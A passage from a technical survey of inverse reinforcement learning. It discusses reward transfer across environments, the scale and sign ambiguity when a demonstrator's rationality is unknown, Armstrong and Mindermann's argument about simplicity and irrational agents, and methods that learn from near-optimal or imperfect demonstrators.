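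They tested an approximate version on a 10 × 10 grid where the observer could only add or remove walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two rules that drew mazes at random. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. With a single maze, even the best of 100 random layouts left an error above 5, which is enough to confuse the cell worth 10 with the cells worth 1.

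### Using the reward in a new environment

In the Danish car-tax study that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers used the preferences they had recovered to simulate other tax rates. They predicted that lowering the tax on new cars and raising it on petrol would leave most citizens better off, increase revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Such a forecast can be wrong even if the model fits past behaviour perfectly.

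The 80/20 policy in the two-state example shows how. Among the rewards that explain it are one with v = 0 in both states and one with v(L) = 0 and v(R) = 4. Suppose the environment changes so that both actions in L lead back to L. An agent there can no longer affect its future, so only immediate rewards matter:

| Reward | Stay in L | Move from L | Chooses "move" in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
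| v = 0 | −1.609 | −0.223 | 80% |
| v(L) = 0, v(R) = 4 | −1.609 | −2.223 | 35% |

Both rewards fit the old behaviour exactly, but the first makes "move" the better action and the second makes "stay" better. If the second reward is the true one, an agent in L that acts on the first loses 0.85 of return, where return includes the bonuses for randomness.

The problem is worse for rewards that can depend on the next state. Suppose that moving out of L used to succeed every time but now leaves the agent in L one time in ten. The reward for trying to move but staying in L never affected the old behaviour, so it could be 100 or −100, and the average reward for the action could change by 10 in either direction. Skalse and colleagues generalise this in Theorem 4.2. For any choice of average rewards for the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function produces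 exactly those averages in the new environment and is still indistinguishable from the true reward in the old one.

The proof treats each state-action pair separately. The rewards for the possible next states must average to one given value under the old transition probabilities and another under the new ones. These two linear equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are linearly independent. The theorem applies to any data computable from the action values Q, including optimal and noisily optimal policies. It doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action, as in the table above.

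Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define successful reuse for this simpler class. A recovered reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each of them, the policy optimal for the recovered reward is at most ε suboptimal under the true reward. Transfer is exact when ε is zero. They cite their earlier result that exact transfer to a set containing some environment and all small variations of it is possible if and only if the reward is known up to a constant.

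They then show that the rank condition can't guarantee even approximate transfer when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations. Their example has two states, 0 and 1, with a reward of 1 for being in state 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. In the first environment, actions don't affect the next state. In the second, one action in state 0 makes the agent more likely to stay there, by a small amount β, and all other actions are equivalent. The rank condition holds for every β above zero. But when β is small, the demonstrators' choices barely affect their return in either environment, so their behaviour is also nearly optimal under the negative of the true reward. An observer who recovered the negated reward and used it in an environment where actions do matter would lose about 4.81 of return, compared with the 10 earned by staying in state 1 for ever.

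Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank condition with principal angles, which measure how far apart two sets of directions are. Here, each set contains the reward changes that are undetectable in one environment. Both sets include adding a constant to the reward, and the angle between the remaining directions shows how different the environments are. In the two-state example, the angle is 15 degrees for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and less than half a degree for 0.5 and 0.51. Keeping the discount factor at 0.5 and swapping the effects of the two actions gives 53 degrees, so changing the transitions would be more useful to this observer than changing the discount factor.

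If there are at least two demonstrators and their environments are sufficiently different, a reward under which all of them are close enough to optimal is provably ε-transferable to any transition probabilities. An algorithm can find such a reward with high probability in on the order of K²/ε̂² steps, where K is the number of demonstrators and ε̂ is the permitted suboptimality.

### When partial identification is enough

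A reward can be safe to reuse in a particular environment even if the demonstrations don't determine it up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition for an observer who has exact policies from two environments and wants to use the reward in a third. Every reward that fits the two policies leads to the right behaviour in the third environment if and only if the observer would learn nothing new about the reward from a demonstration there. In matrix terms, adding the third environment must raise the rank by exactly n, the number of unknown values it introduces. If the rank rises by more, some rewards that fit the first two policies would fail in the third environment.

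Exogenous variables often pass this test. We still don't know how much the farmer enjoys sunshine, but that doesn't affect the right decisions in a different climate, as long as the farmer still can't control the weather. In the investment model, two environments with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict the firm's behaviour at a volatility of 0.6. Rolland and colleagues also simulated a 400-state grid with wind that pushed the agent one extra step. The demonstrations never identified the reward up to a constant, but demonstrations under four different wind distributions were enough for the recovered reward to work under any other distribution, and further demonstrators added no information. The researchers suspect that the number required depends on how many directions the wind can take.

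A similar theorem holds for discount factors. If the environment has an action that commutes with every other action, meaning that their order doesn't affect where the agent ends up, policies for two discount factors are enough to predict behaviour at any third. An action that changes nothing always commutes with the others. The condition is not necessary, since the prediction also worked on a grid where the edges prevent the actions from commuting exactly.

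With a single demonstrator, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can guarantee approximate transfer only when the transition probabilities change slightly. For larger changes, the observer needs demonstrations from more environments, and these are often hard to obtain. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider a robotics laboratory that can easily change the weight or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. They ask which environment the operator should work in next, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator is noisily optimal with a known temperature.

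Their method measures the information in an environment by the curvature of the optimal value as the feature weights change. If the curvature is high in some direction, a small change in the weights in that direction noticeably alters the policy. If it is zero, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal the change. In the two-option example, the curvature with respect to the first option's reward is p(1 − p)/λ, where p is the probability of choosing that option. With λ = 1, the curvature is 0.16 for a demonstrator who picks the first option 80 per cent of the time. It falls to about 0.01 at 99 per cent, where an observer rarely sees the second option chosen.

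The algorithm first collects demonstrations from each available environment until the estimated reward is reliable enough to calculate these curvatures. It then repeatedly picks the environment that provides the most information in directions where earlier demonstrations provided little. Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds the worst suboptimality across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. The same rate applies to environments outside the available set, except for an error that more rounds cannot remove. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

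## Scale and sign: separating the reward from the demonstrator's rationality

The results so far for noisily optimal demonstrators assume that the observer knows the temperature λ. For instance, the theorem of Skalse and colleagues on noisy policies assumes a known, positive rationality β = 1/λ. Observers of people or animals rarely know β. Without it, even a complete description of the demonstrator's policy doesn't determine how large the rewards are or whether the demonstrator is pursuing or avoiding them.

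### Rationality times reward

The 80/20 choices in the two-option example imply that β(r₁ − r₂) = log 4 = 1.386. If β is unknown, this is one equation with two unknowns. The table shows three of its solutions.

| β | r₁ − r₂ | What the demonstrator is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | Prefers the first option and usually picks it |
| 2 | 0.693 | Prefers the first option half as much, but is twice as sensitive to the difference |
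| −1 | −1.386 | Gets more reward from the second option, but tends to pick the worse one |

More data would make the estimate of the product of β and the reward more precise but would not separate the two. Scale is the unknown size of β, and sign is whether β is positive or negative.

The same is true of long sequences of decisions. The demonstrator maximises reward plus λ times the entropy H. Dividing this objective by a positive λ does not change which policy is best, so the policy depends on the reward only through βr, where β = 1/λ. A demonstrator with a negative β also maximises βr + H, so it balances avoiding reward against keeping its policy random. If an observer multiplies β by any nonzero number and divides every reward by the same number, the predicted policy stays the same in every environment.

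Demonstrations from extra environments therefore don't help. In the two-state example, the observer could infer from the policies for two discount factors that staying in R earns 1 more than staying in L, but only by knowing that λ was 1. If λ were 3, the same two policies would imply a difference of 3.

Not knowing λ doesn't affect ratios. With λ = 1, the policy for the true reward fixes two combinations of the four rewards at 0.5 and 1.5. If λ is unknown, these values become 0.5λ and 1.5λ, so the second is still three times the first.

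An optimal demonstrator's choices don't reveal the scale of the reward, because only the frequency of mistakes shows how much reward a mistake loses, and an optimal demonstrator makes none. Optimal behavior is the limit as β goes to infinity, where the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1 whether that option is better by 0.01 or by 100.

Other kinds of data also leave the scale undetermined when the person's judgement is perfect. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who can rank any two gambles over runs without error, where a gamble might be a 30 per cent chance of one run and a 70 per cent chance of another. These rankings reveal the relative sizes of differences in return, but every positive multiple of the reward still fits them. The rankings do determine the sign, provided the person ranks the better gamble higher.

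### Conventions that fix the scale

The simplest convention is to assume a temperature, usually λ = 1. This measures reward in units of the demonstrator's noise, so a reward difference of 1 between two options makes the better one e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the other.

Another approach is to fix the total size of the reward. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features and require the squared weights to sum to 1. Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, instead require nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Ruling out negative weights also fixes the sign, but only because the observer has already decided which features are good and which are bad.

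The observer can also treat one weight as known, as Self, Coleman and colleagues do in *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their demonstrator controls a linear system, such as a simple vehicle, and minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. Their equations hold if every weight is zero, and also for any positive multiple of the true weights, so they assume the value of one weight on control effort. They say this loses no generality, which is true if the aim is to find the optimal controller.

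In the two-option example, the three conventions give different answers from the same data:

| Convention | r₁ − r₂ | β |
|---|---|---|
| β is 1 | 1.386 | 1 |
| The rewards add up to 0 and their squares to 1 | 1.414 or −1.414 | 0.98 or −0.98 |
| The first option is known to be worth 10 dollars more | 10 | 0.139 per dollar |

The second convention does not determine the sign. The third can be used to measure how rational the demonstrator is, provided that the 10 dollars are the only difference that matters to the demonstrator.

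### When the scale matters

An agent that only needs an optimal policy for the inferred reward can ignore the scale. An observer predicting how the same demonstrator will behave in a new environment can also ignore it if β stays the same, because the prediction depends only on the product of β and the reward.

The scale matters when the observer compares the reward with something measured in other units, such as the price of starting in R instead of L. It also matters for comparisons between people. Suppose one commuter takes the train on 80 per cent of days and another on 99 per cent. If both have β = 1, the train is worth 1.39 more than the alternative to the first commuter and 4.60 more to the second. But they may value it equally, with the second commuter's β being 3.3 times the first's. A transport authority that could improve the service for only one of them would need to know which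 is true.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) lists a scale normalisation among the conditions for using route-choice models to estimate the value of time or the effect of a policy on welfare. The welfare estimate depends more on this normalisation. If a traveller's weights are −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per dollar, a minute is worth 40 cents, and doubling both weights does not change this. But doubling one traveller's weights and not the others' does change the sum of welfare across travellers.

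Even ratios can mislead if the noise differs from place to place. Tran and colleagues describe models in which each state or road link has its own scale. A driver who splits 80/20 at one junction and 99/1 at another may care more about the second choice, or may find the signs there easier to read.

### How a zero gradient loses the sign

Some algorithms cannot determine the sign of the reward even though they assume that the demonstrator is optimal. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and J(θ) is its expected return. If the demonstrator's parameters maximise J, the gradient of J is zero at those parameters, so the algorithms look for a reward that satisfies this condition. They can estimate the gradient from recorded runs, which avoids working out the optimal policy for every candidate reward.

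The gradient is linear in the reward, so if it is zero for some reward, it is also zero for every multiple of that reward, including negative ones. Qu and colleagues choose the reward that makes the estimated gradient as small as possible, but they mention only the positive multiples. The gradient is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, so a zero gradient cannot distinguish the best policy from the worst.

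Let p be the probability of choosing the first option in the two-option example, and let Δ = r₁ − r₂. Apart from a constant, the demonstrator's objective is pΔ + λH(p), and its slope is

Δ − λ log(p / (1 − p))

At p = 0.8 the slope of the objective is Δ − 1.386λ. If the algorithm has to infer both Δ and λ, the slope is zero with Δ = 1.386 and λ = 1, and also with Δ = −1.386 and λ = −1. The second pair reverses the sign of the objective, so choosing the first option 80 per cent of the time gives the demonstrator the lowest possible value.

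The sign of the reward can be ambiguous even without a negative temperature. Metelli and colleagues test their method on a controller whose action is a fixed multiple K of the current state, plus noise. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the squared state and the squared action. The policy has one parameter, K, so the zero-gradient condition gives one equation and fixes only the ratio of the two weights. The condition therefore holds whether the reward penalizes large states and actions or favors them.

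The algorithm can recover the sign by checking the curvature of J. In the two-option example, the second derivative of the objective at p = 0.8 is −6.25λ, which is negative for λ = 1 (a maximum) and positive for λ = −1 (a minimum). With several parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. If it is negative definite, any small change in the parameters lowers the return, so the policy is at least a local maximum.

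Metelli and colleagues first construct a set of reward features that all make the gradient zero. They then calculate the Hessian for each feature and treat it in one of three ways:

- If the return curves downwards or is flat in every direction, they keep the feature.
- If it curves upwards or is flat in every direction, they reverse the feature's sign.
- If it curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, they discard the feature.

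Finally, they choose the weights for which the return falls most steeply, on average, as the policy departs from the demonstrator's. Discarding features keeps the calculation fast, but they acknowledge that it can exclude the best combination. *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a stricter version that keeps only features with a negative definite Hessian.

In a simulated taxi task, an agent learned faster from the reward that Metelli and colleagues recovered from 100 demonstrations than from the true reward. It learned very slowly from the reward that a standard maximum-entropy method recovered with the same features. Metelli and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that the standard method doesn't guarantee that the demonstrator's policy is a maximum under the recovered reward. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, however, and a reward can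 speed up learning without being the demonstrator's own.

The second-order test can give a sign only because it assumes that the demonstrator is at a maximum of its reward. If the demonstrator minimised its reward, the test would return the wrong sign. An upper limit on the demonstrator's suboptimality also rules out the negated reward if the observed behaviour would be more suboptimal under that reward than the limit allows.

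### Watching a learner improve

A demonstrator that is still learning provides evidence that a finished expert cannot, because the direction in which its behaviour changes shows what it is learning to do. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the learner updates its parameters by the rule

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ ∇J(θₜ)

where αₜ is the learning rate. The observer looks for the reward whose gradients best match the observed steps.

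Suppose a learner in the two-option example has no bonus for randomness, starts by choosing each option half the time, and adjusts the log odds of choosing the first. The slope of its return is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂), which is 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.347 if the first option is worth 1.386 more. After one step with a learning rate of 1, it chooses the first option 58.6 per cent of the time, compared with 41.4 per cent under the negated reward. The two rewards therefore lead to different behaviour during learning, although both would satisfy a zero-gradient condition at the end.

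An observer who knows the learning rates can also calculate the scale. If the rates are unknown, the observer can recover only the learning rate times the reward from the steps, much as noisy choices give only β times the reward. In this case, Ramponi and colleagues estimate the rates and the reward in turn, and they fix the sign by requiring every rate to be positive. This is again an assumption about the demonstrator, but a mild one when the demonstrator is visibly improving.

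They tested the method on a grid with five kinds of region, where the learner's reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the policy parameters and had enough runs to estimate the gradient accurately, it could recover the weights from a single learning step. With only five short runs per policy, it needed several steps. The researchers normalised both sets of weights before comparing them, so the test covers only the weights' relative sizes, not their scale. The method also worked for learners that used other algorithms, such as Q-learning, which improves estimates of action values instead of following the gradient of the return. It is less clear whether the method would work for people, since the paper offers only a general similarity between human learning and gradient methods.

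### Any reward fits some planner

An observer can misjudge a demonstrator even with a well-chosen β, because people have systematic biases that a single rationality parameter cannot represent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about an agent whose rationality is completely unknown.

One model describes a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, and has to infer the planner and the reward from them.

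Armstrong and Mindermann's first premise is that behaviour alone places no limit on the reward. Any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. They compare this to Hume's argument that no statement about what is the case implies what ought to be.

Ignorance of this kind is a problem for an agent that tries to help. Suppose the agent must choose one of two options for a person, and the reward for each option could be anything from −1 to 1. Always picking the first option could lose the person 2 units, the worst possible result. Tossing a coin could still lose 1 unit on average, and no rule guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that for any policy, some reward makes it at least half as bad as the worst case.

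The second premise is that some of the simplest explanations are useless, so choosing the simplest one, as scientists often do, cannot be relied on to find the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them. The table shows five planner-reward pairs that fit the optimal policy in the two-state example. The last three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

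| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans ahead to maximise return | 1 for staying in R, 0 otherwise |
| Plans ahead to minimise return | −1 for staying in R, 0 otherwise |
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving out of L or staying in R, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for moving out of L or staying in R, 0 otherwise |

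Any program for a planner and a reward can generate the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs need only a program for the policy and a few extra lines, so they are always close to the minimum complexity. None of them gives useful information about human error, because the first two imply that the person never makes a mistake and the third implies that every action is a mistake.

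The third premise concerns the sign. Suppose we reverse the sign of the correct reward and change the correct planner so that it reverses the sign again before planning. The policy is the same, and the new program is longer by little more than two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same behavior in every environment.

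The fourth premise, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture, is that any explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable explanation has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. Nobody has found a simple method for separating people's goals from their errors, despite a very long search.

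### Can simplicity be rescued?

The conjecture is the weakest step. A very complex explanation can still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour, because the behaviour comes from a complicated brain. If the brain contains something like goals and a planning process, the shortest program for the policy may have to describe them. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the correct one. But this would not determine the sign of the reward, because the negated pair would still be almost as short as the correct one.

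The negated version is only "almost as short" as the original, so a preference for shorter programs could still favour the original. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, and the two minus signs add ten bits, the original is about a thousand times as probable as its negation. However, this advantage depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for minimising but none for maximising, the negated version could be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their results depend on the language, and that one could even design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program. Designing such a language would require already knowing which pair is correct.

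Other measures of simplicity don't clearly do better. One could penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy takes hardly any longer to run than the policy alone. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that one could then use one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

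A more promising approach is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this situation, yet they lead to the same action. Alice's algorithm would distinguish them, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, while the other estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if they are bad. But the observer must know that a variable labelled as the probability of winning actually represents it, and nothing in a human brain has such a label.

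Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot be derived from observation alone. A small example is the assumption that β is positive, which settles the sign of the reward for a noisily optimal demonstrator. An algorithm that learns β and the reward together still needs some other way to fix the scale. People seem to share many normative assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of these assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient. They call one early attempt promising, in which a noisily rational planner is adapted to the demonstrator's systematic errors.

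## What assuming a near-optimal demonstrator adds

A near-optimal demonstrator may make any kind of mistake, as long as its suboptimality under the true reward is at most some number ε. The feasible reward set then contains every reward r for which

max J_r(π′) − J_r(π) ≤ ε

where J_r(π) is the expected return of the demonstrator's policy π under r, and the maximum is over all policies π′. The observer doesn't have to know how the frequency of a mistake depends on its cost, as with a noisily optimal demonstrator. But the observer does have to supply ε, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

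In the two-option example, let Δ be the reward of the first option minus that of the second. A demonstrator who picks the first option 80 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.2Δ per choice if the first is better, and 0.8|Δ| if the second is better. If this loss is at most ε = 0.2, Δ can be anything from −0.25 to 1. The softmax model with λ = 1 gave a single value, 1.386, which is outside this range, so the two models can give incompatible results for the same data.

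When ε is zero, the feasible set is the same as for a perfectly optimal demonstrator. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, argue that this set is too strict because it excludes every reward under which the expert is suboptimal, however small the loss. In their example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake is excluded, and so is a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, although the expert loses only 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second. They propose measuring how well a reward fits by the size of this loss.

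Assuming a near-optimal demonstrator also makes some large problems manageable. Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the whole feasible set can require observing the expert at least once in every state, even if the rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Their algorithm instead checks one candidate reward at a time, testing whether the expert's estimated loss under that reward is small enough. In the linear case, the number of samples it needs to learn about the transitions depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

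### Why a bound on mistakes can settle the sign

Reversing the sign of the reward turns the worst policy into the best one. The demonstrator's suboptimality under −r is therefore J_r(π) − min J_r(π′), the amount by which it beats the worst policy under r. Adding its suboptimality under r gives

(max J_r − J_r(π)) + (J_r(π) − min J_r) = max J_r − min J_r = D

where D is the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. The suboptimality under the negated reward is thus D minus the suboptimality under the true one. If the latter is at most ε, the former is at least D − ε, which is more than ε whenever ε is below D/2. A bound below half the range of returns therefore always excludes the negated reward.

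For an agent that starts in L in the two-state example, the best return is 1 and the worst is 0, so D = 1. The table shows three demonstrators, one of whom moves out 80 per cent of the time when in L and stays 80 per cent of the time when in R.

| Demonstrator | Return | Loss under true reward | Loss under negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves once, then stays in R | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 80/20 policy | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
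| Stays in L for ever | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the 80/20 policy, a bound of 0.4 admits the true reward and excludes its negative. A bound of 0.6 does the same, although it is above D/2, because this demonstrator is better than the bound requires. A bound of 0.7 admits both rewards, and a bound of 0.3 excludes both.

### Small rewards and constant rewards

Halving a reward halves the demonstrator's suboptimality, so any reward, including a negative one, passes the test once it is scaled down enough. With a bound of 0.4, the 80/20 policy rules out a reward of −1 for staying in R but not −0.5, under which the loss is 0.32. Constant rewards always pass, as they do with an optimal demonstrator.

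A proof by Lazzati and colleagues contains a simple case of this. The expert has one decision to make and always takes the same action. That action has an unknown reward θ between −1 and 1, and the alternative has a reward of zero. If the expert is optimal, θ is between 0 and 1. If the expert's reward may be up to U below the optimum, θ is between −U and 1.

They also allow for a known minimum loss, L. A positive L excludes constant rewards, since nobody can lose reward under them. In the one-choice example, a positive L leaves only values of θ from −U to −L, because an expert who always takes the same action and is known to be losing reward must be taking the worse one.

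A bound in units of reward means little until the observer fixes the scale. Requiring D = 1 would make ε a fraction of the range of returns. This would exclude constant rewards, and any ε below 0.5 would also exclude the negated reward. But the set of rewards with D = 1 is awkward to search because it is not convex. It contains r and −r but not their average, zero.

Kim and colleagues' linear programme described the rewards of an optimal demonstrator. Their paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses a more convenient scale, in which all rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. It also multiplies returns by 1 − γ, so D is 0.5 for the true reward in the two-state example.

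This scale makes a reward with the wrong sign harder to rule out. The negated reward has a value of −1 for staying in R, so one has to add 1 to every reward and then divide by 3 to make the total 1. The division reduces the 80/20 policy's loss under the negated reward from 0.32 to about 0.11, which is less than its loss of 0.18 under the true reward on the same scale. Any bound on the loss that admits the true reward therefore also admits its negative.

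The problem gets worse in larger environments. If one of 2,000 state-action pairs carries all the reward, the same procedure divides the negated reward by 1,999, which makes it nearly constant. The observer then needs further information to rule out the negated reward, such as a comparison with a policy known to be worse.

### Adding imperfect experts to an optimal one

In *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study what an observer can learn about an optimal expert's reward by also watching imperfect experts. For example, a racing team can observe its test drivers and trainees as well as its professionals. They assume one optimal expert and several imperfect ones, each with a known limit ξ on how far its expected return falls below the optimal expert's from any starting state.

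An optimal expert's behavior puts no upper limit on the penalties for the actions it avoids. If an imperfect expert takes some of those actions and is known to lose at most ξ by doing so, their penalties are limited, because the sum of the penalties on the expert's actions, weighted by its discounted visits, can't exceed ξ.

Suppose a second person in the two-state example always stays in the state they start in, with ξ = 1. Starting in L amounts to two discounted visits to L, so the penalty for staying there is at most 0.5. This penalty is exactly 0.5 under the true reward, but it is 1 under the penalties-only reward, which gives −1 for staying in L and for leaving R. The second person's behaviour therefore rules out the penalties-only reward, which the optimal demonstrator's behaviour alone could not do.

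An imperfect expert adds no information if it behaves just like the optimal one, or if the limit ξ on its suboptimality is very loose. Poiani and colleagues give an example where it does add information, with two actions whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The optimal expert takes one action and the imperfect expert takes the other, with ξ = 0.5. The optimal expert's choice shows which reward is higher, and the imperfect expert's choice shows that the difference is at most 0.5. This limit on the difference removes a quarter of the rewards that were still possible.

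The limit can sometimes come from knowledge about the imperfect expert. If it has the same reward as the optimal expert but a discount factor of γ′ instead of γ, and rewards are between 0 and 1, then ξ can be

2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

For discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51, this limit is about 0.08. For 0.9 and 0.8, it is 10, the highest possible return, so it excludes no reward functions. Poiani and colleagues derive a similar limit for an expert who planned with slightly different transition probabilities. They also suggest deriving ξ from how similar the two policies are, but a limit that follows from the policies alone holds for every reward function, so it can't exclude any.

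Their theory also applies when the expert's loss has a known minimum instead of a maximum. This minimum puts lower limits on the penalties, which excludes constant rewards.

The smaller set can take more data to estimate. Poiani and colleagues prove that the problem is never statistically easier than with the optimal expert alone, and that it can become harder if an imperfect expert rarely takes some of its actions. The observer has to estimate how often those actions occur to know how much they limit the penalties.

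### Learning from imperfect demonstrators only

Kim and colleagues do without the optimal expert. Each of their K demonstrators has its own declared bound, and the observer keeps only the rewards that satisfy all the bounds. This is still a linear problem. The observer looks for a reward r and a value function v that satisfy the dual constraints given earlier for an optimal demonstrator, and for each demonstrator k also requires

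(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − Σ d_k(s,a) r(s,a) ≤ ε_k

where d_k is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it adds up to 1. The same v serves for all the demonstrators, because the best achievable return doesn't depend on who is demonstrating.

A new demonstrator can only remove rewards from the set, and Theorem 3.5 gives a condition that guarantees it removes some. Let α be the share of the new demonstrator's discounted visits that go to state-action pairs no earlier demonstrator visited, and let m be the number of pairs the earlier demonstrators visited. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's bound is below α/m. The proof uses a reward that is 1/m on every pair the earlier demonstrators visited and zero elsewhere. The earlier demonstrators are all optimal under this reward, but the new one falls short of optimal by α/m, so a bound below α/m excludes the reward.

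This condition is sufficient but strict. If the earlier demonstrators have visited 400 pairs, the new bound must be below 0.0025 even if the new demonstrator visited none of them. The exact condition is that the bound is lower than the new demonstrator's largest loss under any reward still in the set.

Two further theorems concern how closely the observer can approximate the feasible set of an unobserved optimal demonstrator. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the truly optimal policy's largest loss under any reward the observer hasn't ruled out. Both theorems assume that the declared bounds are correct, so that they don't exclude the rewards the observer is looking for.

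Theorem 3.6 is for demonstrators who are near-optimal, at least in combination. For any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, the error is at most the same weighted average of their bounds plus the total absolute difference between the averaged occupancy measure and the optimal one. This holds because returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so a mixture's suboptimality is the weighted average of its members' suboptimalities, and because rewards are between 0 and 1, so a small change in visits can't change the return by much.

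Theorem 3.7 does not need anyone to be close to optimal. Take a wrong reward, under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. The theorem requires a correct reward and a demonstrator with two properties:

- Under the correct reward, the demonstrator's loss is within δ of its declared bound.
- The optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator is larger under the wrong reward than under the correct one.

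The demonstrator's loss under the wrong reward is the optimal policy's loss plus this lead. The optimal policy's loss is more than δ and the lead is more than the bound minus δ, so their sum exceeds the bound, which rules out the wrong reward. If there is such a demonstrator for every wrong reward, the error is at most δ. Under a slightly stronger version of the condition, a finite number of demonstrators is enough for any positive δ, but the proof doesn't give the number.

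The theorem explains how several people who each know a different part of a task can together reveal what none of them does well. A bound set cautiously, far above the demonstrator's real loss, is valid but no longer satisfies the theorem's requirement. An observer can't check this requirement directly because it involves the unseen optimal policy.

Even if the error falls to zero, the ambiguity of an optimal demonstrator remains, and the constant reward is still in the set.

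### Choosing a reward that is not trivial

Kim and colleagues choose a single reward by comparing the demonstrators with a baseline policy that they assume is much worse, such as acting at random. They select the feasible reward under which the demonstrators' average return exceeds the baseline's by the most. A constant reward makes this difference zero. If the demonstrators beat the baseline under some reward, negating that reward makes the difference negative, so the comparison also determines the reward's sign.

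The choice need not be unique. Suppose the two-state demonstrator is optimal and the baseline always stays in L. If the rewards for staying in L and leaving R are zero, the demonstrator's advantage depends only on the sum of the rewards for leaving L and staying in R. A reward of 1 for staying in R then gives the same advantage as 0.5 for staying in R and 0.5 for leaving L.

They also describe two other ways to exclude trivial rewards, which are to require a minimum penalty on every state-action pair that no demonstrator visited, or to use known differences in performance. For example, if Ann's return exceeds Ben's by at least 0.1 and Ben's exceeds Carla's by at least 0.2, then D must be at least 0.3 under every remaining reward.

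Kim and colleagues tested the baseline method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that could carry the agent to other cells. Demonstrators knew how to use some of the portals and otherwise took the best route that ignored them. In one series of tests, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on, up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other series, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. Every demonstrator supplied 100 runs and had a declared bound of 0.1. The table gives the optimal policy's loss under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

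| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly good | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly good | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Equally limited | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Equally limited | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method fits one reward to all the recordings, on the assumption that the demonstrators are noisily optimal. When the demonstrators are equally limited, most recordings show people walking past any given portal, and adding demonstrators hardly changes that proportion. The feasible-set method can learn from the one demonstrator who uses the portal.

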